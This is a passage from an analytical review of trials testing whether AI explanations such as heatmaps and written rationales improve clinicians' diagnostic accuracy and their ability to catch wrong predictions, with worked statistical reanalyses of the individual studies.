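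Suppose doctors get 70% of cases right alone, 80% with the prediction, and 76% with the prediction and explanation. A trial without the prediction-only condition would show a six-point benefit from "explainable AI", even though adding the explanation lowered accuracy by four points. The insulin study shows why that condition is needed. Doses were significantly better in the explained condition than in the unaided one, but the part of the improvement due to the explanations was not significant by itself.

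### Designing the comparison

Researchers often show the same clinicians the same cases three times, adding information each time. This design needs fewer clinicians because each serves as her own comparison, but the effect of the explanation can't be separated from anything else that changes between sessions. By the last session, a clinician has practised the task and become familiar with the model, and she may remember some cases, all of which could make the explanations look better than they are. She may also be tired or bored, which would make them look worse. A gap of several weeks makes the cases harder to remember but does not remove the effect of practice.

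Rotating the conditions deals with most of this. It requires three groups of clinicians and three sets of equally difficult cases:

| | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Set 1, alone | Set 2, prediction | Set 3, prediction and explanation |
| Group B | Set 2, prediction and explanation | Set 3, alone | Set 1, prediction |
| Group C | Set 3, prediction | Set 1, prediction and explanation | Set 2, alone |

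Every condition appears once in each session and once with each set of cases, and nobody sees a case twice. However, clinicians who have already seen explanations may treat later predictions differently. Assigning each clinician at random to a single condition avoids this, but the groups will differ somewhat in skill by chance, so the trial needs more people.

The correct answers for the test cases should come from a source such as a biopsy, not from clinicians' opinions. If a panel of specialists supplies the answers, explanations written in the specialists' terms may lead clinicians to agree with the panel more often without making their diagnoses more accurate. Because doctors biopsy only suspicious moles, however, test cases with biopsy results will be harder than those in an ordinary clinic.

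The number of clinicians often limits a trial's precision more than the number of decisions. Ten clinicians who each read 65 images make 650 decisions, but these are not independent, because each clinician's habits affect all 65 of their answers. Similarly, if 100 doctors all read the same 16 images, the result may not hold for other images.

### The Oxford ultrasound study

Nicolson and colleagues at Oxford included all three conditions. Ten clinicians estimated fetal age from 65 images in each stage, with at least 24 hours between stages. Their mean error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days with the model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw explanations in the form of matching patches from older scans. The error therefore fell by 7.8 days with the model's estimate and by another 1.4 days with the explanations. Without the middle stage, the full 9.2-day reduction would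 have been credited to the explanations.

The remaining 1.4 days may be due to chance. The clinicians' mean errors had a standard deviation of 6.6 days with the estimate and 4.2 days with the explanation. Treating the two stages as separate groups of ten people gives

standard error = √(6.6²/10 + 4.2²/10) ≈ 2.47 days

95% interval ≈ 1.4 ± 2.1 × 2.47, or −3.8 to +6.6 days

where 2.1 is the multiplier for groups of this size. The explanations could have reduced the error by almost a week or increased it by almost four days. The difference is not significant, but the study was too small to show that explanations have no effect.

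This calculation, like the significance test in the paper, does not account for the same ten people taking part in both stages. Nicolson and colleagues also list each person's change, which allows a better estimate. Six clinicians improved, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by 0.4 to 4.6 days. The changes have a standard deviation of 4.3 days, so the 95% interval for the average gain is about −1.7 to +4.5 days. This interval is narrower because subtracting one of a person's results from the other removes the effect of her general skill, but it still includes zero. If the true gain is 1.4 days and other clinicians vary as much as these did, a trial would need about 80 clinicians to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

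The clinicians always saw the explanations last, so practice may account for some of the gain. Sonographers normally work out fetal age by measuring parts of the fetus, such as the circumference of the head, and are not trained to judge it by eye, as they had to do here. The model's estimate would probably have helped them less if they had been allowed to measure. The model's mean error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by copying its estimates.

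Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped them tended to have improved. One clinician whose error rose by 4.4 days wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". But nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions of AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not have known in advance for whom to switch the explanations off.

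### Weight of advice

Nicolson and colleagues also measured how far the model moved each estimate, using a standard measure of reliance called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate)

Suppose a sonographer's unaided estimate of gestational age is 190 days, the model's is 210 and her final estimate is 206. The weight of advice is (190 − 206) / (190 − 210), or 0.8, because she moved four-fifths of the way to the model's estimate. A value of 0 means she kept her original estimate, 1 means she adopted the model's, a negative value means she moved away from it, and a value above 1 means she went past it. The formula does not include the true age, so weight of advice measures how much she relied on the model but not whether that reliance was appropriate.

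The average weight of advice was 0.65 with the model's estimate and 0.71 with the explanation, but the difference was not significant. The formula divides by the difference between the first estimate and the model's, so it gives erratic results when the two are close. The researchers therefore left out cases where they were within a week of each other. The first estimates came from the unaided stage, at least a day earlier. People rarely give exactly the same answer when they judge the same image twice, so some of the change in their estimates probably had nothing to do with the model.

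The overall share of estimates that fell within the model's suggested range barely changed, from 70% to 73%, but individual clinicians differed widely. The share rose from 49% to 98% for one clinician and fell from 97% to 69% for another.

### Two melanoma studies and a brain-scan study

A research group in Heidelberg tested explanations on far more clinicians. Its model labels and outlines features on the image that dermatologists look for, such as grey patterns or an irregular arrangement of blood vessels. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) used all three conditions. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) omitted the unaided condition and tracked the dermatologists' eye movements. Biopsies had confirmed the diagnoses in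 both studies. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of melanomas and the percentage of harmless moles that a dermatologist classified correctly.

| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 116 (109 in the unaided comparison) | 76 |
| Images per participant | 14, one of them shown twice | 16 |
| Accuracy alone | 66.2% | Not measured |
| Accuracy with prediction | 72.3% | 79.9% |
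| Accuracy with prediction and explanation | 73.2% | 82.7% |
| P value for adding the explanation | 0.34 | 0.013 |
| Participants who did better, worse or the same with the explanation | 52, 34, 30 | 34, 20, 22 |
| Model's own accuracy in testing | 81% | 86.5% |

The explanations made a significant difference only in 2025. Chanda and colleagues suggest several reasons. The 2025 participants only had to make a diagnosis, whereas those in 2024 also had to rate their confidence and their trust in the model. The newer model was more accurate, and it showed only the explanation it was most confident about, which may have been less confusing. But a more accurate model should also have helped the dermatologists who saw only its prediction, so accuracy alone doesn't explain why the explanations added more.

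The explanations may have been equally useful in both studies. The 95% confidence intervals calculated from the P values are roughly −1.0 to +2.8 percentage points for the 2024 gain and +0.6 to +5.0 for the 2025 gain, so they overlap considerably. If the true gains were equal, chance would still produce a gap this large about one time in five. Together, the studies are compatible with a gain of one or two percentage points.

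Practice may account for part of that small gain. In both studies, the participants saw the same images in each stage, at least two weeks apart, and the explanations always came last. In 2025, the researchers cited radiology studies to argue that doctors remember few medical images. That makes it less likely that the dermatologists recalled particular moles, but they could still have become better at the task or paid closer attention the second time. The average gain was 2.8 points. With eight melanomas and eight harmless moles, one more correct answer raises a dermatologist's score by 6.25 points, so the gain amounts to less than one extra correct diagnosis for every two dermatologists.

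The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant. It amounts to about seven more correct answers among 875, and 31% of the changes that the heatmaps prompted were wrong.

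This example also shows how easily the prediction's benefit can be credited to the explanation. Ud Din and colleagues say that 23 of the 34 studies that explicitly measured clinical decisions found that explanations had a positive effect. They count the neurosurgeon study among the 23 and cite the whole rise from 82.5% to 88.5%, although 5.2 of the 6 points came from the prediction. The 23 therefore can't be read as a count of studies in which the explanation itself improved decisions.

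### Step-by-step reasoning in radiology

The best evidence for written rationales comes from Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and had them diagnose the same 20 cases in random order. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list. One group had no AI help. The other three saw answers from GPT-4, each in a different format. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4.

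| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% for the top diagnosis, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

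Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the bare diagnosis (interval 0.3 to 14.2). Each radiologist worked under only one condition, so practice with the same cases cannot explain the difference. But the groups had only 23 and 24 people and could have differed in skill. When the researchers adjusted for experience and other characteristics, the advantage was no longer significant at the 5% level.

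A more serious problem is that asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. A radiologist who followed the one extra correct answer, and would otherwise have been wrong, would score five percentage points higher. More accurate diagnoses could therefore account for much of the 7.2-point difference.

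Spitzer and colleagues found that the step-by-step group still did significantly better in a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct. But the step-by-step format had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were both correct in every format, or both incorrect in every format. On these cases, the radiologists' accuracy was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list of five diagnoses and 89.6% with the bare diagnosis.

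The researchers point out that this restriction removes the cases in which AI help mattered most. The objection is reasonable for a hospital choosing the best format, since the hospital can benefit whether the improvement comes from the predictions or the explanations. But testing whether the explanation itself helps requires predictions of equal quality. The restricted comparison also uses fewer cases, so it could have missed a real effect. A cleaner experiment would have the model write its reasoning once for each case, then show some radiologists the whole text and others only the final diagnosis.

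Spitzer and colleagues think GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise its mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed an incorrect diagnosis about 30% of the time when it came with the reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time when it came with little or no explanation.

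GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the four groups, so even the group of radiologists that benefited most would have done better by always following it. A newer model would probably get more of these cases right in every format. Explanations might then be useful mainly for persuading radiologists to accept correct answers rather than for helping them find errors.

### When more detail lowered accuracy

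Explanations can also make decisions worse. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, most of them radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians read ten images without AI help and ten with each of four AI displays, which became more detailed during the experiment. The model behind the displays was 81% accurate.

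The clinicians were about 74% accurate when they saw only the model's classification, and adding a probability for each class made almost no difference. When the display also showed where the model had located the tumour, accuracy was 7.3 points lower than with the classification alone, and when it added confidence levels for the location, accuracy was 6.8 points lower. Both drops were significant. The most detailed display also took longer to use, and clinicians found it harder to understand. They were still more accurate with every display than without AI.

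The fixed order is a weakness here too, but it could have had the opposite effect from the one in the melanoma studies. Clinicians who had already classified 30 images may have been less careful with the next 20, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of the extra detail. The drop of about seven points is less than one image in ten.

Another problem with the comparison to unaided work is that the researchers collected the answers differently. Clinicians chose a diagnosis when working alone, but with the AI they rated how far they agreed with its suggestion, and the researchers counted agreement as making the same diagnosis. Only those who disagreed had to choose one themselves. Agreeing with a suggestion takes less effort than making a diagnosis, so part of the AI's apparent benefit may come from this difference. The problem affects all four displays equally, so it cannot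 explain the differences between them.

### Why acceptance and trust are not accuracy

Many studies measure whether clinicians accept a model's advice, which is easier than measuring whether their decisions improve because it requires no correct answer. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured acceptance among 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made decisions about written cases before and after receiving a model's advice, which came alone, with SHAP values or with a clinical explanation. The researchers varied the order of the formats to balance out order effects. Clinicians accepted the advice most when it came with a clinical explanation, and those who accepted more advice also tended to report more trust and satisfaction.

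This is useful evidence about wording, because a clinician who sees a list of SHAP values still has to work out what they mean for the patient. However, greater acceptance improves decisions only if clinicians accept more of the right advice than of the wrong advice.

Suppose a clinician and a model disagree about 20 yes-or-no cases, and each is right about ten of them. With one display, she accepts the model's answer in ten cases, five where it is right and five where it is wrong. With a more persuasive display, she accepts it in 16 cases, eight where it is right and eight where it is wrong. Her acceptance has risen by 60%, but she is still right in only ten cases, because she has corrected three more of her own mistakes and adopted three more of the model's. A third display might lead her to accept the model's ten right answers and no others. She would then be right in all 20 cases, but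 in a study that measured only acceptance, this display would score the same as the first.

Trust has the same limitation. In the 2024 melanoma study, explanations raised the dermatologists' trust in the model by about 18% and their confidence in their own diagnoses by about 12%, but their accuracy hardly changed. Chanda and colleagues regard this as a benefit because clinicians may be more willing to adopt a system they trust. But a dermatologist who is more confident and no more accurate may be less likely to ask for a second opinion when she is wrong. In the breast study, the displays that lowered accuracy had no significant effect on trust, so a hospital could not have detected the problem from the clinicians' trust ratings.

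Explanations do not always increase trust either. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) reviewed ten studies. Explanations increased trust in five, had no significant effect in three, and increased or reduced it in the other two, depending on the explanation. The reviewers warn that more trust is not necessarily better, since clinicians can trust wrong advice too much as well as right advice too little. In the Oxford study, agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1 on a five-point scale after the clinicians saw the explanations, though this could have been chance.

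### The quality of the evidence

The trials with an unaided condition generally found that predictions helped. The additional effect of explanations was usually small or uncertain, and negative in the breast study. Ud Din and colleagues' review suggests that most of the other research on medical images is too weak to change this assessment. They searched five databases up to November 2025 and found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. About two-thirds had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% at high risk of bias. In 21 studies, specialists inspected the explanations or clinicians answered questionnaires about them, but nobody measured whether decisions changed. Only 12 were controlled experiments on diagnosis.

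The reviewers conclude that similar cases and counterfactuals look more promising than heatmaps. Their strongest evidence is a randomised experiment in which 118 people who were not medical experts preferred counterfactuals to two kinds of heatmap. However, the advantages were in understanding, trust and satisfaction. In another experiment, similar cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%, but there were only 16 readers. The Oxford study also used similar cases and found no significant gain. It is therefore too early to say that either format improves clinical decisions.

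It is also unclear which clinicians benefit. In the 2024 melanoma study, people with more experience examining moles with a dermatoscope gained slightly more from the explanations, but the 2025 study found no link between benefit and years of experience. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues in which annotations improved the accuracy of emergency and internal medicine doctors but did not significantly improve that of radiologists. This may be because specialists already know where to look. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not prove that the groups differ, and the studies used different tasks and measures of experience.

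Few researchers have tested explanations during real care. In one study in Ud Din and colleagues' review, 45 emergency physicians received a model's predictions and heatmaps while reading chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. This shows that a tool can perform well in testing without affecting the decisions it was built to support. Because the physicians saw the predictions and heatmaps together, the study cannot establish whether either would have had an effect in a different setting.

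The most important measure is whether patients do better, but Ud Din and colleagues report that measurements of patient outcomes are "notably absent" from the studies they reviewed. Their search covered only medical imaging, so studies of other tools, such as those that predict risk from patient records, may have measured them. To isolate the effect of explanations, a trial would have to give some clinicians a model's predictions alone and others the same predictions with explanations, then follow both groups' patients. A melanoma trial could count missed cancers and unnecessary operations.

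A trial to test whether explanations improve patients' health would have to be large, because explanations change few decisions and many of those changes would not affect the patient's health. If explanations lowered the rate of a complication from 10% to 9%, the trial would need about 13,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if researchers randomised whole clinics, because patients at the same clinic share doctors, so their results are not independent.

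## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a wrong prediction

A hospital that has a clinician review every prediction mainly wants her to catch the wrong ones. Average accuracy is a poor measure of whether she does, because a good model's few errors hardly affect the average. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases. When a clinician sees only the prediction, she gets 84 of those 90 cases right, and 5 of the 10 where the model is wrong. When she also sees an explanation, she gets 88 of the 90 right, but only 2 of the 10. Her total rises from 89 to 90, even though she is now wrong in 8 of the 10 cases where the model errs, up from 5.

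Researchers therefore have to include enough model errors and report them separately. Some studies include none. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, and acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired participants' performance. Trials that do include errors tend to have few. Each dermatologist in the 2025 melanoma study probably saw only about two wrong predictions, judging by the model's accuracy in testing.

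### Models biased on purpose

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues overcame this shortage by training some models to be wrong. They recruited 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 American states. Each clinician received nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. The cases included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused the respiratory failure.

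Eight of the nine cases are relevant to the effect of explanations. The clinicians worked on two without AI, as a baseline, and on six with a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps. In both groups, three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from a biased one.

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The fault was visible in the model's heatmaps, which highlighted areas of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia.

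| Help from the AI | Accuracy | Change from baseline (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard prediction | 75.9% | +2.9 points (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard prediction and heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased prediction | 61.7% | −11.3 points (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased prediction and heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions did about four times as much harm as the standard predictions did good. Based on these figures, clinicians who weren't shown heatmaps would do better without AI if more than about a fifth of the predictions came from a biased model.

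With the heatmaps, clinicians recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points they had lost (95% interval −2.7 to +7.2). The heatmaps may have had no effect or may have reversed more than half of the loss, but they are very unlikely to have reversed all of it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not help clinicians recognise the biased models, though "did not help much" would fit the interval better. There is no sign that the heatmaps made things worse. With the standard model, clinicians who saw them did slightly better than those who didn't, but that difference could also be due to chance.

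Jabbour, as reported by Malcom and Smith, says clinicians missed the signal because they have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. When the explanation highlights bone, the clinician has to know that the colours mark what drove the prediction, not where the disease is. She then has to recognise the coloured area as bone, work out that the model is using bone density as a proxy for age, and give the prediction less weight. Each clinician had three biased predictions to learn this from, while the dermatologists who audited the melanoma classifiers compared hundreds of images.

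The trial used written cases in a survey, and half of its AI predictions came from biased models, far more than a hospital would knowingly tolerate. It therefore can't show how often clinicians would miss such errors in practice. Much of the demand for explanations rests on the claim that clinicians will overrule a model when they can see that its reason is bad. The trial does test this claim, and under favourable conditions, because the bad reason was visible on the screen.

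### Rationales for lay people

A heatmap leaves the interpretation to the viewer, so a written rationale might do better. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared heatmaps, written rationales, similar images and a bare prediction. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. The preprint gives the more detailed figures, and two university accounts of the published paper agree with it on the main results. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* repeats the preprint's estimates for lay people, and Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports the same ranking of the formats for physicians.

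In the first part of the study, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The researchers chose the images so that the AI was right about exactly ten of the 12 for every participant. In the second part, 153 primary care physicians and 320 medical students each typed up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of various skin diseases. The AI got about 79% of these photographs right.

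The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four kinds of help:

- the AI's prediction with its confidence;
- the prediction with a Grad-CAM heatmap;
- the prediction with three similar images that carried the same diagnosis;
- the prediction with a written rationale from GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images.

The experiment also varied when people saw the AI's advice. In half of the conditions, people decided first, then saw the advice and could change their decision. In the other half, they made their first decision with the advice visible and a second after it was hidden.

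A separate image classifier, not GPT-4V, made the diagnoses. The researchers then gave GPT-4V each diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to write a justification. The rationales could therefore reflect the actual basis for the classifier's diagnosis only by luck. The similar images were also one-sided, because they always illustrated the diagnosis the classifier had chosen.

Lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with the AI's help. The average conceals two opposite effects:

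| Help from the AI | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong, and in every row the loss is about 1.6 or 1.7 times the gain. If an explanation had helped people tell good advice from bad, its row would show a larger gain and a smaller loss. Instead, people seem to have followed the AI more whether it was right or wrong.

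The evidence for this is moderate. Compared with bare predictions, rationales significantly widened the gap between results when the AI was right and when it was wrong, by 11.3 points (95% interval 1.0 to 21.6). The difference between rationales and bare predictions was not significant in either case alone.

Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations, and lay people did not seem to share their standards. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people gained about 9 points more from a rationale than from similar images, and 11 or 12 more than from a heatmap. When the AI was wrong, rationales also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy.

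The rationales seldom contained made-up details. In one case, the AI classified a harmless but irregular mole as a melanoma on the grounds that one half did not match the other. The description was accurate, and asymmetry is a standard warning sign of melanoma, so a lay person who checked the image would have found the stated reason to be true.

### What average accuracy leaves out

The figures in the table allow a rough calculation of when rationales are worth having. If the AI is right in a share a of cases, the average change in lay people's accuracy is

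with a rationale: 13.4a − 21.1(1 − a) = 34.5a − 21.1

with the prediction only: 8.6a − 14.6(1 − a) = 23.2a − 14.6

Rationales and bare predictions give the same average when 11.3a = 6.5, where a is the AI's accuracy, so rationales give the higher average if the AI is right in more than about 57.5% of cases. But at that accuracy, people would do 1.3 points better without any AI. Rationales are better than no AI when accuracy is above 61.2%, and bare predictions are better than no AI when it is above 62.9%. By this criterion, rationales are the better choice whenever the AI is worth using.

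The thresholds are approximate because the estimates behind them have wide margins of error. Everyone in the study also used an AI that was right 83.3% of the time, and people who saw more errors might learn to follow it less.

A more serious objection is that average accuracy counts every mistake equally. In 1,200 decisions, the study's AI would be right 1,000 times and wrong 200 times. Compared with predictions alone, rationales would produce 48 more correct answers when the AI was right and 13 fewer when it was wrong, a net gain of 35. But each extra correct answer might spare someone with a harmless mole an unnecessary appointment, while each one lost reassures someone who has a melanoma. In that case, the rationales would do more harm than good if a missed melanoma were more than about 3.7 times (48/13) as bad as an unnecessary appointment, and most people would put the ratio far higher.

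In general, under these assumptions, rationales are the worse choice when

cost of a missed melanoma / cost of an unnecessary appointment > 4.8a / 6.5(1 − a)

An AI that was right 95% of the time would raise the threshold to 14, which a missed cancer probably still exceeds.

The assumption about the gains is reasonable because, with the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which was not significant. The assumption about the losses is deliberately pessimistic, since some of the AI's errors were false alarms, like the irregular mole. A developer could replace both assumptions by reporting each format's gain and loss separately for melanomas and harmless moles.

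Average accuracy also doesn't show which patients the errors harm. Jenna Wiens, a senior researcher on the respiratory failure trial, gives the example of a model trained on data in which doctors had underdiagnosed heart failure in women. The model could learn to assign women lower risk scores. If most patients were men, the clinicians' overall accuracy might still rise.

### Whether physicians resisted wrong advice

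The results for physicians look much more reassuring. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of physicians' first-choice diagnoses changed by no more than about two points with any format, and none of the changes was significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resisted the errors because they checked the explanations against what they already knew, and Columbia DBMI describes expertise as a safeguard against them.

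However, the physicians had little accuracy to lose. Their task was much harder than the lay people's, and without the AI their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. A physician who switches from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis has followed bad advice, but her accuracy stays the same.

Lay people lost between a fifth and a third of their accuracy when the AI was wrong. The same proportional loss would have lowered the physicians' accuracy by only 2 to 4 percentage points, which the study was far too small to detect. About half of the 153 physicians made an unaided decision first, and the AI was wrong on two or three images for each of them, which gives about 190 decisions. If the physicians were as accurate on these images as on the rest, only about 22 of their unaided decisions were correct, or five or six for each format. The images the AI got wrong may well have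 been harder than average, which would make these numbers even smaller.

The comparison between physicians and medical students was meant to control for task difficulty, because both groups did the same task. Xu and colleagues call a participant "deferential" if she was wrong on every image that the AI got wrong. Physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely than students to be deferential, and participants who knew more about skin disease were 7.3 points less likely than those who knew less. Both differences were significant.

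The definition has the same weakness. A physician who ignored the AI and had an 11.5% chance of being right about each image would get all two or three images wrong about 74% of the time, and would then be counted as deferential. Someone who knows more diagnoses is also more likely to get one right without help, so the lower figure for physicians may reflect their knowledge of skin disease rather than how they treated the advice. The measure works better for lay people, because someone who ignored the AI and was right 70% of the time would get both images wrong only about 9% of the time.

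A more informative measure would be how often physicians switched from their initial diagnosis to the AI's wrong one, because that doesn't depend on whether the initial diagnosis was right.

Other results are more favorable to the physicians. With the AI, their first choice was correct in about 33% of cases, up from 11.5%, and the correct diagnosis was among their three choices in nearly 60%, up from 16.1%. Many of them apparently added the AI's suggestion to the list without putting it first, which is sensible when they can't check the advice. But they made limited use of good advice, since copying the AI's answer every time would have made their first choice right in about 79% of cases. When they resisted wrong advice, it may have been partly because they were reluctant to take any advice.

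Rationales also seem to have helped physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with rationales. This benefit persisted when the AI was wrong, whereas the other formats weakened the correlation in those cases. It could matter even if diagnoses don't improve, because a doctor who knows when she is unsure can refer the patient to a dermatologist. By contrast, the evidence that physicians did best with only a prediction is weak. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with a rationale, but the interval for the difference runs from 20.7 points worse with rationales to 4.4 points better.

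The hospital clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' trial had a baseline accuracy of 73%, which fell by 11.3 percentage points when the predictions were biased. Xu and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, in which primary care physicians used one of two dermatology tools. The gap in the physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin shrank with the tool that was 84% accurate but grew with the one that was 47% accurate. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians may adopt more of a weaker tool's errors, especially in difficult cases such as images of dark skin.

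An experiment on antidepressants had similar results. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs and colleagues (2021) had 220 clinicians choose drugs based on descriptions of patients with depression, with and without a model's recommendations. Some recommendations were deliberately wrong, and the researchers varied the accompanying explanations. The recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices overall. Wrong recommendations with brief, easy-to-understand explanations made the choices significantly worse. A panel of experts set the correct answers, which is a weak standard for antidepressants because several drugs may be reasonable. Still, the task was part of the clinicians' ordinary work, and their expertise did not prevent these wrong recommendations from worsening their choices.

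Together, these results make it likely that knowledge gives clinicians some protection against wrong advice, because a clinician who is sure of the right answer can keep to it. They do not show that physicians in general are immune to wrong advice, or that the explanations enable them to resist it.

### Seeing the advice first

Xu and colleagues also argue that people defer more to an AI when they see its advice before forming their own opinion. Columbia DBMI presents this as the weak point in relying on physicians as a safeguard against AI errors. Zewe reports that the researchers favour asking for the user's diagnosis before showing the AI's advice.

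The preprint's figures are less definite. When the advice came first, the share classed as deferential was on average 8.4 percentage points higher among lay people and 19 points higher among physicians who received rationales. Neither difference was significant after the researchers adjusted for age, experience and other characteristics, and the estimate for the physicians fell to about 12 points (interval −4 to +29). The physicians' figures also use the definition of deference that can't distinguish following the AI from not knowing the answer.

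Final accuracy was almost the same in both orders. It differed by half a point among lay people (interval −1.7 to +2.6) and by two points among physicians, whose interval of −9.1 to +5.0 is too wide to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. An order effect is plausible, since a first impression can easily affect how someone reads an ambiguous image. This study did not demonstrate a benefit, but it does justify testing the order properly.

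### When an explanation lets someone check the answer

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld explain such failures more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves on advice alone only to the extent that it lets the person verify whether the answer is correct. Describing how the model reached its answer is not enough. A route drawn through a maze is a good explanation because anyone can trace it to see whether it reaches the exit, which is much quicker than solving the maze.

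An explanation can help a clinician catch a wrong prediction only if the clinician can check its claims and the prediction follows from them. For example, a model might warn that a patient should not have penicillin because her record lists a severe allergy to it. The clinician can open the record, and if the allergy is there, the warning is justified.

The rationale for the irregular mole met the first condition but not the second. Anyone could see that the mole's halves did not match, but harmless moles can be asymmetrical too. Checking the claim therefore made the wrong diagnosis look better supported. Most medical signs likewise raise or lower the probability of a disease without settling the diagnosis.

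The diagnosis usually doesn't follow from anything a heatmap shows. The heatmaps in the respiratory failure trial could at best show that a prediction was made for a bad reason. Such a prediction may still be right, since an 80-year-old patient with thin bones may also have pneumonia. A clinician who spotted the bias would have had to set the prediction aside and diagnose the patient herself. On average, clinicians doing this would have been about 73% accurate, the same as without any AI.

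Heatmaps should be more useful when seeing the finding is nearly enough to make the diagnosis. A radiologist who has overlooked a small fracture may recognise it at once when somebody points to it. But the heatmap has to highlight the right place, and in Saporta and colleagues' comparison, Grad-CAM did poorly on small findings, which are the ones a reader is most likely to need help finding.

The other evidence is mixed. The shuffled explanations in the insulin study sometimes did harm, although clinicians could in principle have rejected them as medically nonsensical. *To explain or not to explain?*, a review of the arguments for explaining clinical models, also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

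Spitzer and colleagues expected rationales to help physicians verify a diagnosis, but their radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with little or none. The small gain in the 2025 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues fits Fok and Weld's argument better, because a dermatologist can check the outlined features one at a time. The support would be stronger if the gain came from cases where the model was wrong, since an overall gain could also come from dermatologists accepting more of its correct answers.

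In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians given rationales had a better idea of when they were right, which is harder to fit into the argument. The rationales did not let them verify the diagnosis, and did not improve their accuracy more than other formats did. If that result holds up in a larger study, explanations could help doctors decide when to ask someone else, a use that Fok and Weld's criterion misses.

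Checking an explanation also takes time. If it takes as long as making the diagnosis, a busy clinician has little reason to do it and may accept the answer because the explanation reads well. A developer can test for this before release by giving clinicians a mix of right and wrong predictions with their explanations, asking only whether each prediction is correct, and timing them. If they can't tell right predictions from wrong ones better than they do with the prediction alone, or if they need as long as they would for a fresh diagnosis, the explanation is unlikely to help them catch errors in practice.

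## Arranging the consultation between clinician and model

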